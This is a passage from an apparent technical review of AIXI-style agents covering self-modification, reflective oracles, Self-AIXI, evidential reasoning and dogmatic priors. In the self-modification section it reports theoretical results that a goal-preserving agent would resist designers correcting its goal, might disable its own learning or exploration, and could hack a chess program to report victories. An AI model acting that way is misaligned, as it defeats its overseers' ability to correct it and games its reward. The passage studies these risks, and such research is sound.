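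| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of changing its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, however badly it plays. In the worst case, it will afterwards care only about surviving to receive those scores. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options, so it might accidentally wreck its own program. Agents designed, like AIXI, on the assumption that their actions can't affect them will typically be ignorant in this sense. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for its last good move and only 0.9 for everything after it.

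Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, judged by the original utility function. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally and a potential replacement would respond badly to some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so this replacement has a lower expected value than keeping a good policy. The current policy therefore won't choose it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The policies the agent does adopt may still act badly in situations that will never arise.

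Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, which is more useful for safety because a designer can't be sure which one the agent will follow. Under this theorem, the agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do and that its percepts do not depend on its modifications. The second assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment inspects the agent's program and sets its reward accordingly. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program to make it report victories.

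Even where it applies, keeping the original goal may be undesirable. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the goal to improve as the agent learned, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploration usually reduces expected utility.

Everitt and colleagues keep the agent's beliefs about the environment fixed, but their formula also has a consequence for changes of world-model. A realistic agent uses its current beliefs to evaluate every possible successor. Suppose those beliefs include only classical physics, and the agent considers adopting a program based on quantum physics. Wherever the two programs would act differently, the agent will expect the new one to do no better, and usually worse, so it has a reason to reject the change it needs. AIXI avoids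 this problem because both theories are already in its mixture, and shifting weight between them leaves its policy unchanged.

### An agent made of bits in its environment

In the models so far, something outside the environment still runs the agent's program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation in two steps. It first moves the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines what that program actually is. The paper then has the environment carry out the agent's computations as well. One can picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other.

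The best agent is the one whose initial program, π₁, has the highest value:

$$
\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad
V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]
$$

Here *l* is the maximum length in bits that the designers allow for the initial program, and ρ represents their beliefs about how the world works. The agent's tape contains πₜ at step *t*, *u* is the utility function, and γₜ is the weight given to that step.

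AIXI's equation maximises at every cycle, whereas this equation maximises only once, at the start. After that, the laws of the environment determine everything, including what the agent "decides". Only the programmers who write the first *l* bits make a real choice, and they are part of the environment too.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that follow simple rules, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a square patch of cells, and one pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is the one whose heart is likely to last longest. The agent may need to sense its surroundings and dodge these patterns. It does not need to contain a description of the goal, and it may drift away from its original cells.

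This framework can represent an anvil, an upgrade or a human editing the agent's code. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI cannot predict such changes even in principle. Because the framework is so general, no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 based on its program, while giving every other agent 1.

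A common objection is that the definition assumes too little about agents. It contains only a search for the string of bits with the best expected consequences, with no beliefs, learning rule or planning. Wyeth doubts that the result should still be called an agent, since the same formula would describe the design of any tool. The equation states the problem of building a machine that works well in the world, but gives little indication of what the solution looks like.

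### When others can read the agent's program

Soares's *Failures of an embodied AIXI* describes a game in which an agent must change itself to succeed. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated world of robots controlled by programs. One robot will trade only if the other first alters its own program so that it has to complete the trade. The second robot runs AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. AIXItl has no way to alter its program, so it loses the trade.

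Soares says that connecting AIXItl's output to its source code would produce an agent that is no longer AIXItl. A commenter on the post expected such an agent to do badly anyway, because it would start without a good model of self-modification and would probably replace itself with something useless. The commenter added that this applies to any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its environment, and that the player that wins Soares's game has an advantage because its designer knew the game.

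Wyeth considers such situations very rare in practice and compares them to a case in which a doctor will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most people would also fail to produce the pattern, since they have little control over individual neurons. At best they could focus on certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggests that a practical version of AIXI could have a similar ability if its actions included choosing which computations to run and its percepts included their results.

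People share this weakness, but software may face the problem more often because anyone with a copy of a program can inspect it. Wyeth suggests ordinary security measures, such as keeping the code secret.

### Trusting a more capable successor

A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, has to know what each possible successor would do. It can feasibly work this out in advance for a simpler successor, but generally not for a more capable one. Simulating a program step by step requires enough memory for the program and its working data, plus some for the simulator itself. AIXItl has this problem even with an exact copy of itself. It considers programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps per cycle, but testing them all takes it roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps. With *l* = 1,000, that is about 10^301 times the limit for the programs it considers.

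An agent that builds a smarter successor therefore needs general reasons to trust it. A chess novice can be confident that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Researchers call the problem of reasoning this way about smarter agents "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that authors could write realistic characters much more intelligent than themselves.

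Mathematical proof seems a natural tool for reasoning about self-modification, because a short proof can cover infinitely many cases. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Unlike AIXI, it can improve itself. But Orseau and Ring point out that it can't predict changes that come from outside. At most, one could add a procedure for others to submit new code with a proof for the machine to check.

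*Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that approve a modification only if they can prove it acceptable. An agent that acts only on what a formal system proves safe may want to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future proofs, so it would like to prove in general that whatever the system proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents this, because a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

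The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. Each generation could prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites were obviously good.

Loosening the rules can lead to the opposite failure. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day, and may wait if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. If each version can fully trust the next one's reasoning, today's version can argue that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Either way, the button seems certain to get pressed, so today's version waits. Every later version can argue the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares found partial solutions, but no method that avoids both failures in general.

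## What changes when the hypotheses include the agent itself?

An agent can reason about a changed version of itself only if some of its hypotheses could include that version. AIXI has no such hypotheses, because its way of choosing actions is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

A program can approximate each of AIXI's hypotheses from below. AIXI's choices, however, depend on the values of its actions, and estimates of those values may rise or fall. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, so the program never settles on the action AIXI takes. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI is not even "limit computable", which would require only that some program's estimates eventually settle on the right answer, even with no indication of when. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit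 computable, but it is still outside AIXI's class of hypotheses because no program can approximate its policy from below.

If the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's percepts depend on what the second one does, so no hypothesis in the class describes this world exactly. The first AIXI may still predict the second quite well, because its mixture does nearly as well as the best program in the class. But the error bound assumed a grain of truth, and without one, nothing guarantees that the errors will go to zero.

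### Why a larger class only moves the gap

An obvious remedy is to enlarge the class by giving every hypothesis access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program ever halts. With a powerful enough oracle, a machine could work out what AIXI does, so the class would include worlds containing AIXI.

But the agent we want now mixes over the enlarged class, and the argument against a computable universal predictor applies to it too. If a machine with the oracle could compute the new mixture's predictions, another machine with the same oracle could always output the bit to which the mixture assigns lower probability. The mixture would then fail to learn a member of its own class, so no machine in that class can compute its predictions.

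A stronger oracle would make those predictions computable, but the same argument would then apply to the next mixture. Kusum points out that this problem remains for every deterministic oracle.

Meulemans and colleagues describe the same problem for two agents that try to predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, Anne and Bob each show one side of a coin. Anne wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Bob's only hypothesis is that Anne always shows heads, his best policy is to show tails. Anne then needs "Bob shows tails" among her hypotheses, and her best policy becomes tails. Bob now needs that policy among his hypotheses, which changes his best reply to heads, and so on. Each time the missing policy is added, another is missing. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents who draw their hypotheses from that class.

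### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as given and predict only percepts. Hutter suggested early on that one could treat the actions as uncertain too and apply the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter worked out what happens when one does this, and they call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

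Joint AIXI plans ahead as AIXI does, but its beliefs respond differently to its actions. If *h* is the history and *a* the action it is considering, the weight of hypothesis ν becomes

$$
w_\nu(ha) \;=\; \frac{w_\nu\;\nu(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}
$$

where ξ with the subscript *U* is the universal mixture over whole sequences. A hypothesis that made the action likely gains weight, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world it is in.

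Joint AIXI can fail to predict even a very simple world. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, and each percept is a copy of the action just taken. AIXI has a short program that predicts every percept perfectly, whatever the actions are. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions, so none of them contains only the copying rule. If the actions are too complicated for any program to predict, every hypothesis that includes the rule will keep losing weight for its mistakes about the actions.

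Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that the damage can be permanent. Someone who knew the mixture's predictions could choose an uncomputable sequence of actions that makes the mixture assign the correct percept a probability well below one at infinitely many steps.

Rescaling the mixture so that its predictions sum to one lets it learn every deterministic environment, however the actions are chosen. The original mixture's error in the copying world is therefore missing probability rather than a growing expectation of the wrong percept. It might give the correct percept 60% and the wrong one 1%, leaving 39% for the possibility that no percept arrives. Rescaling turns the 60% into about 98%.

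Nobody knows whether the rescaled mixture also learns environments that involve chance. The failure also requires an adversary to pick the actions, whereas a working joint AIXI would pick its own. It might never produce a harmful sequence, but Wyeth and Hutter could not show that it learns to behave well. They think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to keep actions out of the hypotheses.

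### A machine that asks about itself

In the argument against larger classes, the contrary machine did the opposite of whatever the mixture predicted. This produces a contradiction only if the oracle's answers are definite. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a "reflective oracle", which may answer at random when no definite answer would be consistent.

A query to this oracle specifies a machine, an input and a threshold *p*, and the oracle reports whether the machine will output a 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The machine may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent with the machines' behavior.

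In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe a machine that contradicts predictions of its own output. It obtains its own source code, which any program can do, and queries whether it will output a 1 with probability above one half. It then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

- Suppose its probability of outputting 1 is above one half. The oracle must then answer yes, so the machine always outputs 0 and the probability is zero, which is a contradiction.
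- Suppose the probability is below one half. The oracle must answer no, so the machine always outputs 1 and the probability is one, which is also a contradiction.
- Suppose the probability is exactly one half. The oracle may now randomise. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, as required.

The odds depend on the question. If the machine used a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time, and the machine would output a 1 with probability exactly 0.7. The machine can't exploit the oracle, because the oracle's answer at the threshold gives no information about the next bit.

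One set of answers can work for every machine at once, even though the answers affect what the machines do, which in turn determines which answers are right. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem from the same family as the one John Nash used to show that games have equilibria.

A machine can use the oracle to find any other machine's output probability by repeatedly halving the range. It tests 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and ten queries narrow the probability to within about a thousandth. This works even for programs that may compute forever. If a program prints 0 on heads and never prints anything on tails, the oracle assigns 0 a probability between one half and one. Every hypothesis therefore becomes an ordinary probability measure, with no probability lost to computations that never produce an output.

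Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used this device in 2015 to build a reflective version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle. Such a machine can calculate the agent's mixture, estimate the value of each action and choose the best, using the oracle to break exact ties. This makes the agent's policy no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so a world that contains the agent can be one of them.

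### Agents that learn to predict each other

Wyeth and colleagues prove that this class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the class. If such players know the rules of a game and repeat it forever, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do noticeably better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up showing heads about half the time, which is surprising because Bayesian reasoning doesn't require a player to randomise.

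The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. For this case the proof uses Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The chance that each player is using a nearly best reply approaches one. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published an earlier version of this result in 2016. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate these strategies with ever more computing time. Wyeth and Hutter say that nobody has shown the same for AIXI's exact policy.

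Economists had earlier proved that rational players generally cannot learn to predict each other. Dean Foster and Peyton Young, for example, considered payoffs disturbed by small random amounts. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin look exactly equally good, and after a random disturbance they almost never do. But a player who doesn't randomise is predictable, and a good opponent would exploit that. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not include disturbances by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides tie exactly. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that the convergence result doesn't cover games with such disturbances.

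A more serious difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle. The many reflective oracles can differ on how to complete a program that never produces output. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent that models itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of one mind.

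### An agent that predicts its own policy

AIXI plans every future action in advance. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions instead. It keeps two mixtures, one over environments (ξ) and one over policies that it might be following (ζ). As Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, explain, the weight of each policy depends on how well it has predicted the agent's own past actions. The agent then picks

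$$
a_t \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\; Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)
$$

where *Q* is the total reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and behaves afterwards as ζ predicts.

This replaces AIXI's search through all possible futures with a single step of improvement. Suppose Self-AIXI has often pressed the left button out of habit, but calculates that pressing right would be better. It presses right, and that action is added to its history. After many such corrections, ζ assigns them a higher probability, so the agent's estimates of the future begin to include its own tendency to improve. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to MuZero, a family of game-playing programs that also improve a learned policy step by step.

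Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. Their argument works only if ζ contains Self-AIXI's actual policy, and they gave no example of a class for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues gave an example by letting the policies consult a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues independently did something similar.

The argument also needs a technical assumption about actions that the agent doesn't take. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates what can go wrong without it. An agent on an island wants to reach a neighbouring one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, for a value of 1. But if Self-AIXI thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will choose to swim, it values jumping at 0.4, so it stays and never finds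 out that it would have swum.

The assumption rules out this sort of mistaken distrust, but Wyeth thinks making it is close to assuming the conclusion. *A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids the assumption by having the agent sometimes act at random, and proves that this version of the agent becomes nearly optimal.

### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI has a model of itself and a separate model of the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Their agents weigh hypotheses about a whole "universe", and each hypothesis predicts both the agent's actions and its perceptions. This resembles joint AIXI, but they choose the class of universes so that it includes the true one, with the agent in it. They show that a reflective oracle achieves this. They also construct an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can query.

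In such a model, an agent can learn something about other agents from its own action. The standard illustration is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of the same program play each other once. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Imagine an agent that is 80% sure its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice, and otherwise expects an unrelated player who cooperates half the time. Before deciding, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect in either case. It could calculate the value of each action in two ways:

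| Method | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Causal | 1.5 | 3 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If the agent cooperates, universes in which both players cooperate gain weight, and the chance that the opponent cooperates rises from 50% to 90%. If it defects, that chance falls to 10%. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The agent's choice doesn't affect its opponent, so the chance stays at 50% for both actions, and the theory recommends defecting.

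A defender of causal choice would point out that defecting yields at least 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. A defender of evidential choice would reply that a copy will never choose differently, so the agent should compare only the two outcomes in which both make the same choice.

Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule because it opens new routes to cooperation, and because current AI models estimate the conditional probabilities it uses but don't easily support causal interventions. These are reasons to find the rule useful, and someone who thinks defection is rational could accept both. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has described cases where causal reasoners choose inconsistently over time.

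The same agent could use the causal rule, updating the weights of universes only on percepts. According to Wyeth and colleagues, one equation in the original Self-AIXI paper doesn't update on the action under consideration. This would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal reasoner, though they think the omission was probably unintended.

The agents don't need to be told that they are similar. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated policies takes about 2,000 bits, but a universe that runs one policy twice takes little more than 1,000. The universal prior therefore gives the twin universe far more weight than any particular universe with an unrelated opponent. But there are so many more possible unrelated opponents that the agent doesn't start out convinced that it faces a twin. Still, Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this prior, an agent's policy always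 carries some information about its environment.

They also prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to the other agents' actions. Those beliefs may be wrong, and reaching an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

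The evidential rule has trouble with actions that the agent is sure it won't take. If the agent gives defecting a probability of zero, calculating what would happen if it defected means dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every history to have a probability above zero, which they can ensure by including a universe in which everything happens at random. But an agent that is almost certain to cooperate may then have to judge defection mainly by universes in which its actions are random. Wyeth raises a similar question, still open, about what happens to an agent's decisions when it reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next move.

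### Learning a rule about part of the world

Joint AIXI can fail in the copying world because it has no way to hold the copying rule without also holding a theory of the actions. Kusum shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle doesn't have this problem. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits follow no rule that any program could find. The proof that the predictor learns the copying rule goes as follows:

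1. Build a comparison hypothesis that predicts a copy at every even position. At odd positions, where the rule is silent, it borrows the predictor's own forecasts.
2. A machine with the oracle can calculate those forecasts, so the comparison hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class.
3. By dominance, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the comparison hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits.
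4. At odd positions the two make identical forecasts, so the whole difference comes from the even positions, where the comparison hypothesis loses nothing.

If *x* is the sequence and ξ with the superscript *O* is the predictor, this gives

$$
\sum_{t\ \text{even}} \log_2 \frac{1}{\xi^{O}(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\le\; K(\text{rule}) + C
$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest description of the rule and *C* is a constant. If the right-hand side is 50 bits, the predictor can give a correct copy a probability of one half or less at most 50 times, however perverse the odd bits are.

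The ordinary universal mixture fails at step 2. No program can compute its forecasts to a known precision, so a hypothesis that uses those forecasts falls outside the mixture's class, and dominance doesn't apply to it.

Kusum calls a rule of this kind an incomplete model, and proves a more general result for rules that only give a range. For example, a rule might be that whenever the barometer falls, the chance of rain the next day is at least 70%, with no restriction on other days. If the world obeys the rule, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range. The expected sum of their squared distances from it is at most about 0.35 times the length of the rule's description in bits, plus a constant. Solomonoff's bound for a complete hypothesis has the same form, so when an agent knows only part of how the world works, the bound depends only on the length of that part's description.

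The result also covers rules that give exact probabilities for some of the bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the rescaled ordinary mixture can learn such rules. Kusum answers the question for the reflective predictor, but it remains open for the rescaled ordinary mixture.

If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are percepts, the predictor learns the copying world no matter who chooses the actions. An agent can therefore learn how the world responds to it without first understanding itself. But these theorems, like Solomonoff's bound, don't guarantee good forecasts for actions the agent never takes.

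### How much self-modification can these agents describe?

A hypothesis that predicts the agent's actions can also describe a change in how the agent acts. For example, the agent might choose well until an engineer visits, then repeat a single action. The reflective class also contains agents of the same kind as the reasoning agent, so an agent that sees an anvil crush a copy of itself at least has hypotheses in which it and the copy are alike.

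Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent called self-reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle and one mixture over actions and percepts. It chooses only its current action, as Self-AIXI does, and predicts the later ones. One test case is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly. Suppose a successful visit is worth 5, a botched one is worth −10, and the robot has learned that it botches 80% of its visits. Self-reflective AIXI values going in at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −7, so it stays out.

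An agent whose hypotheses include itself doesn't need to recalculate what it would have done at past steps, unlike the modified AIXI that Wyeth designed to handle interference. But if something always swaps its two actions, the agent doesn't notice that what happened differs from what it chose, because it knows only the actions that were carried out.

The island example shows the drawback of this ability. An agent that predicts its own actions can avoid a room where it would malfunction, but for the same reason it may stay out of water in which it would swim well. AIXI has the opposite problem, since it trusts itself unconditionally. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will act almost optimally if it is nearly certain it will keep following its own decision rule. Wyeth has acknowledged a gap in the proof, which is that the agent may undervalue actions it does not expect to take, and doubts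 that the theorem is true as stated.

It seems to matter less whether the agent has one mixture for everything or separate ones for itself and the world. Wyeth shows that, with a shared reflective oracle, the two designs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent with either design can learn whether its actions and its environment are connected.

These hypotheses describe a modification only through its effects on actions and percepts. If an engineer replaced the agent's goal, a hypothesis could predict the new behaviour, but the prediction would not include the goal. The agent can therefore use these hypotheses to predict whether a change will reduce its reward, but designers can't use them to check directly whether the modified agent still has the same goal.

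Improvements are harder to describe than damage. All these agents have unlimited computing power, so a faster processor or a better search method wouldn't help them. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it's unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement. Wyeth regards reflective oracles as a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. That leaves out an agent that has to decide whether to trust a more capable successor.

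*Embedded Agency* also requires an agent to use models small enough to fit inside the world it is modelling. Reflective AIXI and its relatives include the agent in their hypotheses, but no physical computer could hold all of those hypotheses. They also avoid revision the same way AIXI does. An agent that learns it has been reprogrammed shifts weight to a universe it had been considering from the start, in which the reprogramming was going to happen.

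## How strong are AIXI's claims to be optimal?

Researchers often treat AIXI as the best possible agent. Meulemans and colleagues, for example, describe it as a theoretical gold standard. But a policy that does well in one environment may do badly in another, so "best" needs a definition when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Supporters have claimed four kinds of optimality for AIXI:

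- It has the highest expected reward of any policy, averaged over all its hypotheses with the weights of its own prior.
- It has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007.
- It is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
- It is self-optimising wherever that is possible. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, given a long enough history, its prospects approach the best that anyone could achieve from that point on, whichever environment is the true one.

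The first claim is true by definition. The second says the same thing in other words, as long as the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Legg and Hutter took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a policy π the score

$$
\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, V_\nu^{\pi}
$$

Here *w* is the prior weight of environment ν, and *V* is the policy's value there, meaning its expected total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Later rewards usually count for less. AIXI maximises exactly this weighted sum.

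Hutter proved the other two claims in 2002. The fourth is the strongest, but whether it applies depends on the class of environments. If some policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of that class. No policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent has only ever pressed that button. The right button might give 1 or 0, and the agent can't tell which from its history, however long. It loses reward by testing the right button if that button gives 0, or by ignoring it if it gives 1.

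### A prior that forbids experiments

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how little the first three claims guarantee. Their main tool is the "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI follow a fixed policy for fear of what would happen otherwise. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
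3. Combine the two into a new mixture, where ε is a small positive number:

$$
\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu \;+\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi
$$

The new mixture is as universal as the old one. Every computable environment still has a weight above zero, and some reference machine produces these weights.

With ε = 0.01, the hell environment has 99% of the total weight. As long as the agent presses left, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so its observations can't change their weights. If it pressed right, it would expect a 99% chance of never getting any reward again and a 1% chance of getting at most the maximum reward. Pressing right is worth less than 0.01, so AIXI will keep pressing left as long as the ordinary mixture values that policy above 0.01.

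This can make AIXI fail at very simple tasks. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns an average of one third per bit, while random guessing would earn one half. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem, because it loses nothing by deviating when it expects the prescribed guess to be wrong. But if AIXI has a finite lifetime and cares about all of it, ε can be small enough that it never deviates. In that case, every policy has a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it for life.

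Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime of *m* steps. Its reference machine reads *m* extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step, and swaps the agent's two actions or leaves them alone according to that step's bit before the program receives them. All patterns of swapping have equal weight, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. This machine is unnatural because every program has more bits than the agent's life has steps, but the dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss as unnatural.

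The problem disappears in some restricted settings. For example, a Bayesian agent becomes optimal in a world where the latest observation contains everything relevant and the agent can always return to any earlier situation, provided it looks further and further ahead as it ages. The agent can then recover from any mistake and always has enough of the future left to make experiments worthwhile.

### Why prediction does not have this problem

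The same change of prior would hardly matter to a predictor. With ε = 0.01, every hypothesis keeps at least 1/200 of its former weight. The limit on its total squared prediction error over the infinite future therefore rises by at most ½ ln 200, or about 2.6.

For prediction, changing the reference machine changes the error bound by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. This is because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, whereas the dogmatic AIXI does not see what pressing right would have done.

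### Scores that depend on the examiner

The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem, because it also weights environments with a universal prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a test that uses an ordinary prior. An examiner can also choose weights that give an ordinary AIXI a low score. Whatever AIXI does first, some environment gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and a reward of 1 forever after any other. If the examiner gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and divides the rest among the others, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. On another suitably chosen test, a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

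An agent can also score highly without reasoning anything like AIXI. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first 44 steps make up 99% of the total weight. A program could look up AIXI's choices for those steps in an enormous but finite table, do nothing afterwards, and come within 0.01 of the top score.

Pareto optimality is weaker still, because every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For example, any rival to the policy "always press left" must at some point choose a different action after the same history. In an environment that reproduces the history up to the first such point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left and 0 forever if it does not, the rival does worse. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy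 environments", since every policy has some that favor it. They are computable even if the policy is not, because a program only has to store one finite history and one action.

### Is it a mistake not to explore?

Wyeth considers the dogmatic prior a natural result and no real obstacle to the theory. An idea can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a reference machine always puts some knowledge into the prior. If an agent is 99% sure that the right button means permanent ruin, and it earns a decent reward from the left one, it should leave the right button alone.

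Wyeth adds that AIXI's misconceptions can be corrected, because it learns from any history its designers supply. If an engineer presses the right button on AIXI's behalf and a reward follows, that single percept rules out the hell environment.

Wyeth gives a good defence of how AIXI reasons from its prior. The defence doesn't show that AIXI is optimal in a sense everyone should accept, and Wyeth doesn't claim that it does. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine. If the prior contains knowledge about which experiments are dangerous, a designer needs some of that knowledge to choose a good prior.

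Nobody has found a principled way to choose the universal machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight universal machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that no stable set of weights exists. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some trusted machine can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the trusted machine, and their calculations suggest that the requirement would give little protection. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on how long the descriptions of the ordinary machine and the policy are, and a policy such as "always press left" has a short description.

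### Agents that do become optimal

AIXI explores only when doing so maximizes its expected reward under its prior. Other universal agents explore more, and some have guarantees that hold in every environment in their class, whatever the prior. These guarantees concern the gap between the agent's value and the best value any agent could achieve from the same point.

| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the gap |
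|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When exploring looks worthwhile under its prior | It may stay large forever |
| BayesExp | Adds deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent | Its average over time goes to zero |
| Thompson sampling | Acts on hypotheses drawn at random | Its expected size goes to zero |
| AIQI | Sometimes takes a random action | It ends up within any margin the designer chose |

Tor Lattimore proposed BayesExp in 2013. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved asymptotic optimality for Thompson sampling in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Their agent draws a hypothesis, follows the best policy for it long enough to cover almost all of the discounted future reward, and then draws again.

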